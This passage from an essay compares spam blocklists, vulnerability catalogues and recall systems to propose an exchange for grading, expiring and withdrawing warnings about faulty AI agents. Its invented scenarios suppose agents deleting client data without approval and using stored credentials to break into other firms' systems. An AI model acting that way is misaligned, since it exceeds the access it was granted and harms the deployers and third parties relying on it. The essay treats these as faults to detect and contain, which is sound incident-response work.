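Many recipients simply block the senders that a blocklist names. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 65 network operators, of whom 85 percent used blocklists and 59 percent used them to block traffic directly. Recipients also tend to choose the same list. Among some 307,000 mail domains whose bounce messages mentioned a blocklist, more than 90 percent relied on Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in Britain. A sender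 on such a popular list can hardly use email, even though thousands of administrators decided separately to use the list and none meant to impose a ban. The sender cannot appeal to each of them, so its only practical hope is to persuade the list's operator to remove it.

### The rules of good practice

Lewis and Sergeant's guide, also called RFC 6471, came out of an internet research group that could not enforce it. Its main rules for operators are:

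1. Publish the criteria for adding and removing entries, and follow them.
2. Keep a record of why each entry is there, preferably in public. Operators may withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of *spam traps* (addresses that exist only to attract spam).
3. Disclose whether the list covers addresses beyond those with evidence against them.
4. Let entries expire unless the reason for them persists.
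5. Offer a private way to request removal, and reply within two days if possible and seven at most.
6. Never charge listed parties, or require donations from them, for removal or faster handling. Charging the list's users is acceptable.
7. If a detection method misfires, remove every doubtful entry it produced and tell users.
8. Before closing, warn users for a month or more, and never shut down by listing the entire internet.

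The guide also recommends "no questions asked" removal for lists with fast detectors. The list removes an address immediately when anyone asks, and the detector will soon put it back if it is still sending spam. This corrects mistakes quickly and avoids arguments.

These rules require operators to be open about their methods, but they set no limit on errors. The guide even allows "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, provided the published criteria mention them. Recipients must therefore find out for themselves how many innocent senders a list catches, and few have the means.

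### Spamhaus, SORBS and UCEPROTECT

Spamhaus runs several lists with different purposes. InterLIR (2023), a marketplace for internet addresses, explains that one of them, CSS, contains individual addresses directly implicated in sending spam, and that users of those addresses can request removal through a web form. InterLIR also warns that Spamhaus may list an address because other users of the same network send spam. Spamhaus therefore provides the removal procedure that the guide recommends, but people who have not sent spam may still need to use it.

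SORBS, which Michelle Sullivan founded in 2001, had a worse reputation for removals. It used to ask some listed senders for a $50 donation to a charity or legal defence fund before it would remove them. SORBS did not keep the money, but the guide rules out compulsory donations as well as fees, because both look like extortion to the person paying. Old entries may have been another problem, since the new owner of an address could be listed for spam that a previous owner had sent. In a 2016 discussion, *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS* (which includes Hodger, 2016), the buyer of a block of 1,024 addresses complained that SORBS already listed more than 400 of them.

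Proofpoint, the security company that bought SORBS in 2011, closed it on 5 June 2024 without giving a specific reason. It removed the data from all 18 SORBS lists, according to Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* (2024). Sullivan's closing notice in *sorbs is gone* (2024) called the shutdown "effective immediately(ish)", well short of a month's warning. But emptying the lists was a safe way to close, because servers that still consulted SORBS would find nobody listed and keep accepting mail. heise online's *Blocked out* reported fears that spammers might take over the project. Whoever controlled its domain name could tell every server still using the lists which mail to reject.

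UCEPROTECT, a German list, openly breaks the rule on fees. Its Level 1 contains single addresses, Level 2 contains ranges of neighbouring addresses, and Level 3 contains every address on a provider's network. UCEPROTECT calls Level 3 a tool for "hardliners" and warns that it can harm innocent senders, according to Palisade's *UCEPROTECT-Network*. An individual customer can do little about a Level 3 listing, which ends only when abuse across the whole network falls far enough.

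UCEPROTECT automatically removes listings for free seven days after the last abuse, but a network can pay for earlier removal. In 2016 Saeed Osali, a network operator, wrote to a members' mailing list that UCEPROTECT had listed his whole network because of about 0.2 percent of its addresses. He could pay roughly 500 euros or wait until the network had gone a full week without abuse. Another member told him to "Take it as a lesson" (Tim, 2016, *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*).

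The project's head, von Wolfhausen (2009), explained that when a network pays, UCEPROTECT removes all of that network's Level 1 entries, which ends the wider listings. He advised against paying before the spam had stopped, since the network would soon be listed again. His advice implies that payment is not evidence that the problem is fixed. While the removal lasts, recipients also lose accurate entries about addresses that may still be sending spam. The operator also earns more if it lists more networks, whether or not it acts on that incentive.

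Recipients can limit the damage by not using such a list. Worldstream (2024), a hosting company, advises its customers to ignore UCEPROTECT listings, saying that few mail systems rely on them. The company has an interest in making that claim, and Osali believed that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft were using the list in 2016.

### When a list stops working

An abandoned blocklist can do more harm than a badly run one. The Open Relay Database closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept consulting it. In March 2008 it began returning "listed" for every query, and those servers rejected all their incoming mail. Lewis and Sergeant say that when operators of closed lists have listed every address, they have usually done so on purpose, to make administrators remove the dead list from their settings and to stop the flood of queries.

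It can also happen by accident. If an operator forgets to renew the list's domain name, a new owner may direct every name under it to a page of advertisements. Some mail servers treat any address in the reply as "listed", so they reject mail from every sender. A working list can cause the same fault. Spamhaus limits free use and sends an error code to servers that exceed the limit. Servers that misread the code may treat all messages as listed, according to Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient*.

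Administrators can protect themselves from a faulty blocklist with two test queries. By convention, most working lists of addresses include 127.0.0.2 and must never include 127.0.0.1. A server should stop using any list that lacks the first or contains the second. The check takes a fraction of a second, but Lewis and Sergeant found that users do not monitor the blocklists they use well.

### How often innocent users are on the list

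Blocklists treat each address as one sender, but providers often place several customers behind one address at the same time, or give the same address to different customers on different days. To measure how often this affects blocklists, Ramanathan and colleagues collected 151 public lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020, which gave them 2.2 million addresses.

To find addresses that several people used at once, the researchers contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If two separate BitTorrent programs replied from the same address at the same time, at least two users were sharing it. To find addresses that move from one user to another, the researchers searched the logs of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home for devices whose address changed about once a day. They then treated every address in the surrounding block of 256 as moving between users too.

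About 60 percent of the lists contained at least one address that several users shared at the same time, and 53 percent contained at least one that passed from one user to another. The researchers found 29,700 shared addresses (about 1.3 percent of all listed addresses) and 22,700 reassigned ones (about 1.0 percent). These are probably large underestimates, since the methods could detect such addresses only on networks with BitTorrent users or measuring devices.

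The study detected just two users on 68.5 percent of the shared addresses, but 78 on one address. Addresses that were reassigned between customers stayed on a list for three days on average. If such an address passes to a new customer every day, the listing affects the person who caused it for only the first day and other customers after that. Some reused addresses stayed listed for 44 days, the entire second collection period. The study did not measure how many of these people had traffic blocked, because that depends on which recipients used the lists.

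Internet providers have put more users behind each IP address since addresses began to run short. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may now represent hundreds or thousands of users. On the network of Cloudflare, their employer, these shared addresses are three times as likely as others to have their traffic limited, although that traffic looks no more automated. Shared addresses are most common in Africa and in central and south-east Asia, so mistaken blocking affects users in those regions more.

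Combining lists catches more spammers, but it also combines the lists' mistakes. Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu tested this in *BLAG* with 157 public lists from 2016. They used addresses that had sent junk to a public inbox service as spam senders, and addresses that had written to 37 volunteers at their university as legitimate ones. Their system, also called BLAG, starts with a sample of the recipient's normal correspondents and drops listed addresses that belong to them or have a similar listing history. It then widens some of the remaining entries to blocks of 256 addresses, unless the block seems to contain legitimate senders.

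| Method | Spam senders caught | Legitimate senders wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single list, chosen in hindsight | 4.7% | 0% |
| Every address that any list had ever included | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without widening | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| BLAG with widening | 69.7% | 5% |

Widening the entries made BLAG catch more than three times as many spammers, but it also wrongly listed nearly four times as many legitimate senders. Widening every entry without BLAG's checks wrongly listed far more, between 30 and 76 percent of legitimate addresses in the three tests. That is the best available measurement of how many legitimate addresses can be caught by listing whole neighbourhoods, though UCEPROTECT applies its own thresholds and might wrongly list fewer.

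An error rate of 5 percent may be tolerable for email because spam is so common. If half of all sending addresses belong to spammers, 93 percent of the addresses that BLAG flags will be spammers' addresses. If only one in 1,000 did, as in the earlier example of faulty AI deployments, the share would be 1.4 percent.

Newer evidence suggests that lists still disagree about what belongs on them. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked 1.2 million website names against the filtering services of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. About 5,700 names (0.47 percent) were blocked by at least one service, but only seven were blocked by all three. If one list blocks a party, another usually doesn't, which limits the harm to that party unless most recipients use the list that blocks it.

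### e360 against Spamhaus

The best-known lawsuit over a blocklist began in 2006, when e360 Insight sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interference with its existing contracts and future business. e360, an Illinois company run by David Linhardt, sent marketing email for other businesses. Spamhaus had listed its addresses as those of a known spammer.

Spamhaus moved the case to a federal court and argued that the court had no authority over a British organisation. It then decided not to defend itself, and its lawyers withdrew during a hearing, according to CircleID. With nobody opposing the claim, the judge entered a default judgment, which treats the defendant as liable without testing the facts. He awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by Linhardt. According to the district court's later ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9,250,000 of this was for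 work that e360 had hoped to win from prospective customers. e360 also tried to have Spamhaus shut down but failed, according to Techdirt's *e360's $11 Million Win Against Spamhaus… Now Reduced To Just $3*.

Spamhaus then returned to the case and appealed. In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default judgment because Spamhaus had given up its objection to the court's jurisdiction. But the court cancelled the damages and an injunction against Spamhaus (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007), and sent the case back so that e360 could prove its losses.

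e360 made a poor job of it. The final appeal ruling, by Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, records that Linhardt repeatedly missed appointments to give evidence. The company then named 16 new witnesses after the deadline and raised its claim to $135 million. It later reduced this to $122 million, and in closing argument to $30 million. Linhardt's own accounts showed profits of only $332,000 over five years for several companies combined, according to Pinsent Masons. The trial judge excluded the late witnesses and did not believe Linhardt's figures.

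In June 2010 the judge awarded e360 $27,002. The $27,000 was one month's payments from three customers that e360 had lost because of the listing, and the other two dollars were token sums for the remaining claims. Both sides appealed. On 2 September 2011 the appeals court rejected the $27,000 because it was revenue, and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit. The court ordered Spamhaus to pay three dollars, one for each claim.

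Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory, and financially it was. But liability rested on the default throughout, and no court decided whether e360 had sent spam, whether the listing was defamatory, or whether a blocklist is legally a protected opinion. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Spamhaus had a viable defence under Section 230, an American law that protects filtering decisions, but lost the chance to use it through its procedural mistakes. Hamilton observed that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" and only supplied a list, but he was explaining why its staff would not know how many messages recipients had blocked, not excusing Spamhaus from responsibility.

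The ruling shows how hard it is to prove the losses a listing caused. A listed company must show that it lost money because recipients used the list, but it may be unable to identify those recipients, and Spamhaus kept no record of who used its free list. The trial judge still accepted that e360 had lost three contracts because of the listing. An honest company with good accounts might have recovered much more, so an organisation that publishes warnings should not assume that its critics will be as careless as e360.

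### The case for harsh listing

Supporters of wide listings argue that a hosting company can profit from customers who send spam while everyone else deals with the spam. If a blocklist covers only the spammer's address, the host can move that customer to another address and carry on. They say listing the host's whole network works because it harms innocent customers, who then complain or leave and give the host a reason to act.

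UCEPROTECT's technical director, Claus von Wolfhausen, made a similar argument for fees and slow removal when he objected to a draft of RFC 6471. His statement appears in José-Marcio's 2011 reply, *UCEPROTECT's comment on draft-irtf-asrg-bcp-blacklists-07*. Von Wolfhausen wrote that people ignore their faults if the consequences are minor. He said that another list allowed free and immediate removal, and that it was easy to find addresses there that had come off 40 to 50 times in a year and gone back on two or three days later. He said addresses removed from UCEPROTECT's list rarely reappeared, and he took this as proof that their owners had learned to secure their systems.

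The comparison is weaker than it looks because UCEPROTECT removes an address without payment only after seven days without abuse. An address that sends spam every few days therefore stays on the list and never counts as a return, though its owner may have learned nothing. BLAG's data give a more neutral picture of repeat offending. On an average list, 29 percent of removed addresses were listed again during the 11-month study, and 91 percent of those returns came within 30 days. Repeat offenders are common enough to justify some caution about removal, but most addresses did not return.

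José-Marcio replied that a list can educate people without charging them. It could remove first-time offenders at once and make removal harder each time for repeat offenders. This puts pressure on the party with the bad record, whereas a Level 3 listing puts it on customers who may be tied to a contract and not know that their neighbours send spam.

Harsh listing also works only if enough recipients follow it. Recipients don't want to lose legitimate mail, so the more innocent senders a list covers, the fewer administrators will use it to reject messages. Hosts can then ignore the list more easily, as Worldstream does. The argument for harsh listing is most convincing when the host knows about the abuse and could stop it, its customers can easily leave, and a narrower listing has already failed. Nobody seems to have measured whether hosts clean up faster after a wide listing than after a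 narrow one.

### A shared list of unsafe models or agents

An exchange could publish a list of unsafe AI systems for software to check automatically, as mail servers check Spamhaus blocklists. Deployers could consult it before running an agent, and websites before letting one in.

The exchange would first have to decide whom to list. Blocklists name addresses because a mail server can see the sender's address. A website that receives a request from an agent usually can't tell which model is behind it, and the agent may be running on a cloud company's address that thousands of harmless customers also use. A list for websites would therefore have the same shared-address problem as email blocklists unless agents carried identification that others could verify. Deployers can identify a system more easily, because many know which model they run and what it is allowed to do.

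For deployers, the equivalent of a shared address is the model. Suppose 5,000 firms run the same model and it deletes data at five of them. Listing the model would also warn 4,995 firms whose agents are working properly. If the fault occurs only where an agent can delete accounting records without approval, and 25 firms allow that, listing the model together with that permission would warn the same five firms and only 20 others. The share of recipients with a real problem would rise from 0.1 percent to 20 percent. An exchange should therefore list the narrowest combination of model version, tool and permission that the evidence supports, and say so when an entry is broader than that.

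Listing a whole model is somewhat easier to justify than listing a shared address. Strangers behind one address have nothing else in common, so one person's spam is no evidence against another. Deployments of one model all run that model, which may be causing the fault. While the cause is unknown, a temporary entry for the whole model may be reasonable, as long as recipients can treat it as one piece of evidence and not an order to shut down.

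Removing an AI agent from a blocklist is harder to arrange than removing a spam source. A spam trap will soon catch an address that starts spamming again, so a list can remove entries freely and restore them if needed. An agent's rare misbehaviour might not recur for months, so a week without incident would prove little. RFC 6471 recommends that the conditions for removal should match the reason for listing, which suggests repeating the test that exposed the fault. If the bookkeeping firm's agent deleted data in two of 400 runs, the developer would need about 600 clean runs of the same task after a repair, because an agent that still had the fault at the original rate would get through that many only 5 percent of the time. A deployer could get an exemption much faster by showing that its agent no longer has permission to delete anything.

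The exchange could pay for these tests from its members' subscriptions, since the members benefit from an accurate list. If it charged the listed developer, it would have the same conflict of interest as UCEPROTECT, and a small developer might stay on the list because it couldn't pay. To discourage careless requests, the exchange could follow José-Marcio's suggestion and make developers wait longer after each failed test.

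The exchange could not afford to compensate everyone for a serious mistake. If a wrong entry led all 5,000 firms to stop their agents for a day, and each lost $5,000 as the games studio would, the total would be $25 million. In email, the listed sender and its innocent neighbours bear most of the loss from a wrong listing, while the list's operator normally pays nothing. The same would probably happen with AI unless the law or a contract provided otherwise. The exchange can reduce the loss by answering disputes within hours, since a two-day reply would double it in this example. It should also always list one invented model and never list another, so that deployers' software can detect when the list is broken and stop using it.

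Some people will want to list everything from a negligent developer to force it to improve, but many recipients would probably override such a listing. The argument for pressure is in one respect stronger here than for email, because only the developer can repair a hosted model and its customers are the people it most needs to keep. But a few developers supply most of the models in use, so many recipients could not follow the listing without stopping a large part of their work. After overriding it, they might also override a narrow entry that did apply to them.

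## Grading, expiring and withdrawing a warning

A warning that was reasonable at nine in the morning may be too broad, too weak or simply wrong by the evening. A spam blocklist can only add an entry or remove it. A warning about an AI agent can change in more ways, so its sender should state four things and keep them up to date:

- *Grade*: how sure the sender is that the fault exists, and how much harm it could do.
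- *Scope*: which model versions, tools, permissions and settings the warning covers.
- *Expiry*: the date or event after which the warning lapses unless someone renews it.
- *Withdrawal*: a statement that the warning was wrong, or that the evidence no longer supports it.

An exchange for AI warnings should use two words, such as "withdrawn" for a warning that was wrong and "resolved" for one about a real fault that the developer has since repaired. If the warning was wrong, a deployer need only restore its agent's permissions. After a repair, the deployer should also install the new version and search its logs for earlier damage. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international format for emergency warnings, does not clearly separate the two cases. OASIS, the standards body that maintains it, has recorded that "Cancel" may revoke a message or mean that the event is over.

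### Why certainty and severity need separate scales

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) handles grading better. According to WMO's *CAP Alert Elements*, the sender rates severity from "minor" to "extreme" and separately rates certainty as "observed", "likely" (at least 50 percent), "possible" (below 50 percent) or "unlikely".

If an exchange multiplied a fault's likelihood and severity into one score, recipients would lose information they need. A 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $90,000 both give an expected loss of $900. But a firm whose backups limit any loss to $1,000 would expect to lose $900 from the likely fault and only $10 from the unlikely one, which it can work out only if it sees both figures. Recipients also need the likelihood to decide whether to test further, since more testing could settle whether the unlikely fault exists but would add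 little to a report that is already 90 percent certain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades medical device recalls on a single scale that combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the scale's three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. Class II covers both devices that may cause temporary or reversible harm and devices with a remote probability of serious harm. A hospital that knows only that a recall is Class II therefore can't tell whether to expect several mild injuries or, very occasionally, a death.

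However, CAP's certainty scale is too coarse for the acting rule. "Possible" would cover both a 4 percent and a 45 percent chance, so the games studio, whose threshold for shutting down was 25 percent, couldn't use it to decide. An exchange should give a rough percentage, or a range if it is very unsure.

### What moves an item up a level

CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw: it must have a number in CVE (the public register of software flaws), there must be reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and there must be a clear remedy. A failed attack counts as evidence, even one against a decoy system, but scanning for the flaw or a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work does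 not. CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence, according to SC Media.

An exchange for AI could draw the same line. An agent's blocked attempt to delete a client's records would count as evidence, but a laboratory's proof that someone could trick the model into deleting them would not. The condition about remedies fits AI less well, because a deployer may need to know about a fault before the developer has fixed it. Until then, removing a permission from the agent could count as the remedy.

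For years, American federal agencies had to repair flaws in the catalogue by fixed dates. In June 2026 CISA replaced that rule with a graded one, which CISA (2026) describes as rapid repair of high-risk flaws and deferral of lower-risk ones. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from about 7 December, and they no longer have to rank flaws by a general severity score, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, explains. They answer four questions instead. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, including these six:

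| In the catalogue? | Can strangers reach the system online? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a search for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a search for intruders |

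Evidence of real attacks can bring the deadline for fixing a flaw forward from the next upgrade, which may be years away, to 14 days. A flaw gets the three-day deadline even without such evidence if strangers can reach the system, attackers can automate the attack, and success would give them total control. The rule doesn't wait for evidence in these cases because many systems might already be compromised by the time anyone had it.

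Each agency answers the exposure question for its own systems, so two agencies can have different deadlines for the same flaw. This separates the grade of the warning from its scope. The scheme also relies on published assessments, which VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found for only 45.8 percent of registered flaws. Agencies have to judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. In Mascellino's report, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies assess the risks properly instead of ticking boxes.

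The FDA has added an earlier stage to its recalls. Months can pass between a company's letter to its customers and the FDA's recall notice, according to MedTech Dive. In November 2024 the FDA began a trial of "early alerts", which it publishes before it has classified a recall, and in September 2025 it extended them to potentially high-risk problems with any medical device (FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*). One alert came 14 days after the manufacturer Medline wrote to its customers. Each alert has a status that shows whether the FDA is still collecting information, has confirmed the recall, or has added something new (FDA Law Blog's *How Early is Too Early?*). The FDA states how firm each alert is, but it sends weak and strong alerts alike to the whole public. As with WHO's emergency levels, officials use their judgment to decide when an item moves up, without requiring a fixed amount of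 evidence.

### Sending weak warnings to few and strong ones to many

An exchange can warn early and still be accurate by using *graded release*. It immediately sends a weak warning to a few recipients and asks only for steps that take little effort and are easy to undo. As independent evidence arrives, it tells more organisations and asks them to do more.

| Level | Evidence | Recipients | Action |
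|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | One unverified report | The developer, and a few deployers with a similar set-up | Search logs and remove the permission involved |
| Supported | A second report with a separate origin, or an analyst who has read the agent's trace and agrees | Every deployer in scope | Remove the permission involved |
| Confirmed | Someone reproduces the fault or finds its cause | Every deployer in scope, then the public | Install the repair, or pause the agent if nothing less is enough |

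This follows from the acting rule, since weak evidence justifies only actions that take little effort. The few early recipients are also the organisations most likely to find the same fault in their own logs, so telling them speeds up the search for a second report.

An action is reversible if the recipient can quickly restore the earlier state and loses little in the meantime. Removing an agent's permission to delete files usually qualifies, because the deletions can wait. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a database may not, if it leaves some records in the old system and some in the new one. Recipients should write down what they changed and set a time to change it back. A restriction does more harm the longer it stays in place, and without an end date a temporary one can easily last for months.

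### How a warning ages

Security teams have a formula for letting old indicators lapse. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, developed it for MISP, a free platform on which organisations exchange indicators:

score = base score × (1 − (*t*/τ)^(1/δ))

The base score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much the recipient trusts the source and the labels attached to the indicator. The variable *t* is the time since anyone last saw the indicator in use, and τ is the indicator's lifetime, after which the score is zero. The score falls mostly late in that lifetime if the decay speed, δ, is small, and mostly early if δ is large.

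Iklody and colleagues give the example of a malicious file's fingerprint with a base score of 80, a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3. On day 48 its score is

80 × (1 − (48/60)^(1/0.3)) = 80 × (1 − 0.475) ≈ 42.

The fingerprint's score falls from 80 to 72 by day 30 and to 20 by day 55. A recipient that ignores scores below 30 would drop the fingerprint after about 52 days. If someone sees the file again on day 48, the score returns to 80 and the 60-day countdown restarts.

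In the paper's other example, the score of a hijacked web server's address is supposed to halve in two days and reach zero in seven, which requires a δ of about 1.8. The paper mistakenly gives the reciprocal, 0.55, which would leave a score of 80 at about 72 after two days.

*Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) sets the lifetime from data instead. The researchers analysed 583,783 web addresses used for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and nearly 93 million sightings of them. Most of the addresses went out of use within a week, so the researchers chose a lifetime of five days and made the score halve after three. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60 percent of removals were correct and about 40 percent came too early, while the address was still in use. The researchers had treated long-lived addresses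 as outliers when choosing the lifetime, which may explain some of the early removals.

Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* argues that keeping old indicators longer produces more false alarms, which tire analysts and lead them to overlook real attacks.

A fault in an AI agent lasts until somebody changes the model, its tools or its settings, whereas a warning about an attacker's address becomes less useful once the attacker moves on. A confirmed warning about an agent should therefore expire when the faulty version goes out of use, with a review date in case nobody reports that the version has been retired. A warning based on one unverified report should expire after a fixed period, perhaps three days, unless new evidence supports it.

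The reset rule is risky where organisations copy each other's warnings. If a repeated report counts as a new sighting, a false warning can return to its full score every time someone passes it on, and so never expire. When MISP introduced the feature, the score did not yet account for reports of false positives, according to MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019). An exchange should renew a warning only after an independent observation, and should end it at once if it receives a well-supported report of a false alarm.

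### Whether corrections reach the people who got the error

The best measurements come from science, where anyone can count how often researchers cite a paper after its journal has retracted it. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them* cites Hsiao and Schneider's study of PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers, which found that only 5.4 percent of citations made after a retraction acknowledged it. In another study, Schneider and colleagues combined the records of four indexes and found 49,924 papers marked as retracted in at least one of them. Only 3 percent of these were marked in all four. The indexes cover different journals, which may explain part of the gap, but a researcher who checks only one index still can't assume that an unmarked paper is sound.

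The FDA officially checks whether product recalls have worked. It closes a device recall once it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device, and aims to do so within three months. Nearly 74 percent of the 3,934 device recalls it oversaw between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years missed that target, according to GAO (In Compliance Magazine's *Report Says Insufficient FDA Staffing Limits Oversight of Med Device Recalls*). FDA officials said they often lacked the staff to review manufacturers' progress reports or check in person, MedTech Dive reported. A late closure means that the FDA took longer than it intended to establish whether the recall had worked, though hospitals may already have stopped using the faulty device.

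Threat intelligence has examples of corrections but hardly any measurements of them. In January 2018, the MISP community that Iklody and colleagues studied had 845 member organisations and had recorded 10,219 sightings, of which 30 were confirmed false positives. The small number of false positives could mean either that the indicators were very accurate or that few members bothered to report errors.

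In October 2023 CISA (2023) announced that it had removed five flaws in Meeting Owl video-conferencing products from its catalogue for lack of evidence, in the same notice as two additions. Other changes are harder to notice. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks three such catalogues every hour, recorded in November 2026 that the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, had removed a flaw within a day of adding it. ENISA publishes no history of its changes, so an organisation that had copied the list before the removal would have had no public record to alert it. The same month, CISA changed one entry to show that criminals had used the flaw for ransomware, five days after listing it. CISA's old files are public, but it provides no readable list of such edits.

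An exchange knows which organisations received a warning, so it can send them any correction directly. The correction should go by the same route as the warning, with the same identifying code so that software can match them, and recipients should be asked to confirm that they have acted. Anyone who forwarded the warning should have to forward the correction. The withdrawn warning should stay visible with a clear label, as rejected entries do in the CVE register, because a recipient that looks it up and finds nothing may assume that its own copy is still valid. Expiry dates protect recipients who never receive the correction.

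### One false alarm under three policies

In this invented case, an exchange has 1,000 members that run the same coding agent, and 300 of them let it reach stored credentials such as passwords. Pausing the agent costs a member $500 an hour. Removing its access to stored credentials costs $20 an hour, because a few tasks have to wait. Every member does what the exchange asks.

Firm A sees its agent use the payroll system's password during an unrelated task. Two more reports follow, but one of them, from firm C, only repeats what it heard about firm A. The cause turns out to be a misconfigured *connector* (the software that links the agent to other programs) rather than a fault in the model. The connector gave the agent every stored password when it needed only one.

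The exchange could tell everyone to pause at once, verify the report before telling anyone, or use graded release:

| Time | What happens | Broadcast at once | Verify first | Graded release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Firm A reports | All 1,000 members pause their agents | Staff ask firm A for its trace; other members carry on | The developer and 20 members with similar set-ups search their logs; the 20 remove stored credentials |
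| 11:00 | Firm B reports the same from its own logs | Members stay paused | Staff compare the two traces | The other 280 members with stored credentials remove them too |
| 13:00 | Firm C reports the same | Members hear of a third report and grow more confident | Staff examine the third report | Staff check where the report came from; the level stays the same |
| 15:00 | Staff find that firm C copied firm A | Members hear that there were only two reports, and stay paused | Staff discard the copy | Staff discard the copy; members notice no change |
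| 19:00 | Engineers find the faulty connector | The exchange withdraws the warning and members restart | Members with the connector correct its settings | Members with the connector correct its settings; the rest restore credentials |

Broadcasting costs $5 million (1,000 × 10 × $500). The 700 members whose agents had no stored credentials to misuse bear $3.5 million of that. Those members keep working under the other two policies.

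Verifying first avoids lost work but leaves some members exposed. Ten other members have the same misconfigured connector, and each has a 1 percent chance per hour of losing $50,000 through it, so their expected losses over ten hours are $50,000. Graded release costs about $49,000 in restrictions. If five of the ten are among the first 20 recipients, the other five are exposed for two hours, which adds $5,000 in expected losses and brings the total to about $54,000. Verifying first is therefore slightly cheaper in this case.

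Firms A and B observed the problem independently, and the exchange was right to raise the level after firm B's report. But both firms used the same connector, so their reports, though sound, still pointed to the wrong cause. If both reports had named the firms' tools, as a usable warning should, staff might have suspected the connector by noon.

Broadcasting is even worse when a correction fails to arrive. If 100 members miss the 19:00 withdrawal, they lose a total of $50,000 an hour. A warning that expires after 24 hours would limit the loss from the missed withdrawal to $700,000. Without an expiry date, the loss would grow by $1.2 million a day.

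### The same day with a real fault

Now suppose the developer's latest update does make the agent misuse any credential it finds. The agent uses these credentials to get into other members' systems and spread the problem. All three reports are genuine. Firm A has lost $50,000 by 09:00, and the number of members that have lost this much doubles every hour until they remove their agents' stored credentials. The developer reproduces the fault at 15:00 and repairs it at 19:00.

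| Policy | Cost of the false alarm | Members harmed by the real fault | Cost of the real fault, including restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast at once | $5 million | 1 | $5.05 million |
| Verify first | $50,000 | 64 | $3.2 million |
| Graded release | $54,000 | 4 | $250,000 |

The exchange that verifies first warns the 300 members at 15:00, six doublings too late. Graded release costs slightly more than verifying first on the day of the false alarm, but saves about $3 million on the day of the real fault. Broadcasting prevents the most harm, but here the shutdown costs more than the harm it prevents. Broadcasting would be the cheapest policy if each affected member would lose more than about $1.65 million.

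Most of the advantage comes from the cheap action, not from the small audience. If the exchange had asked all 300 members at 09:00 to remove stored credentials, the false alarm would have cost $60,000. The real fault would have cost $110,000, less than half its cost under graded release. A small audience saves money when most first reports get no support. Suppose 19 out of 20 lapse unsupported after ten hours, and the twentieth describes the real fault. Sending every report to all 300 members would cost about $1.25 million, compared with $325,000 if each went to 20 members first. If every report went to everyone, members would also receive 20 warnings for each real fault and might stop responding.

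All of this depends on firm A reporting promptly. The SAFE draft would give it four business days to file its first report with the exchange.

### When graded release fails

Graded release is too slow if the harm spreads before a second report can be made. A fault that starts with one member reaches all 300 after just over eight doublings. If the number of affected members doubles every hour, the fault reaches everyone soon after 17:00. If it doubles every ten minutes, that happens before 10:30, and firm B's report at 11:00 comes too late. A faulty update that reaches every deployer at once leaves no time to wait for a second report.

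An exchange could make an exception based on the new American deadlines. CISA does not wait for evidence of attacks when a flaw is exposed, attacks on it are easy to automate, and a successful attack gives total control. An exchange could likewise send even a single report to everyone in scope if its staff judge that the fault could spread without human help and do permanent damage. It should still ask only for easy, reversible steps, since one report may easily be wrong. Staff would also have to use this exception sparingly, because almost any fault in an agent can be made to sound as though it might spread.

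A real fault may never produce a second report if the agent misbehaves in only one run in 10,000, or if only one deployer keeps good logs. The warning could then stay at the lowest level until it expires, so an analyst's reading of the trace should also be able to raise the level. Two reports from the same monitor may be little more evidence than one, so they should not raise the level by themselves.

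In some deployments, even a limited restriction on an agent is disruptive. If an agent's only job is to install security updates, taking away its credentials amounts to shutting it down and leaves other security flaws unpatched. Its deployer can search the logs and arrange for staff to take over, but has to wait for stronger evidence before doing more.

Early notices can also leak. One of the 20 recipients may tell a supplier or a journalist, and the warning then reaches hundreds of firms without its grade or expiry date. The exchange then gains little by staying silent. It should quickly publish a short notice giving the current level, the scope and the least disruptive useful precaution, so that firms that have heard the rumour don't shut down their agents because of one unverified report.

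## Liability for sharing, for silence and for error

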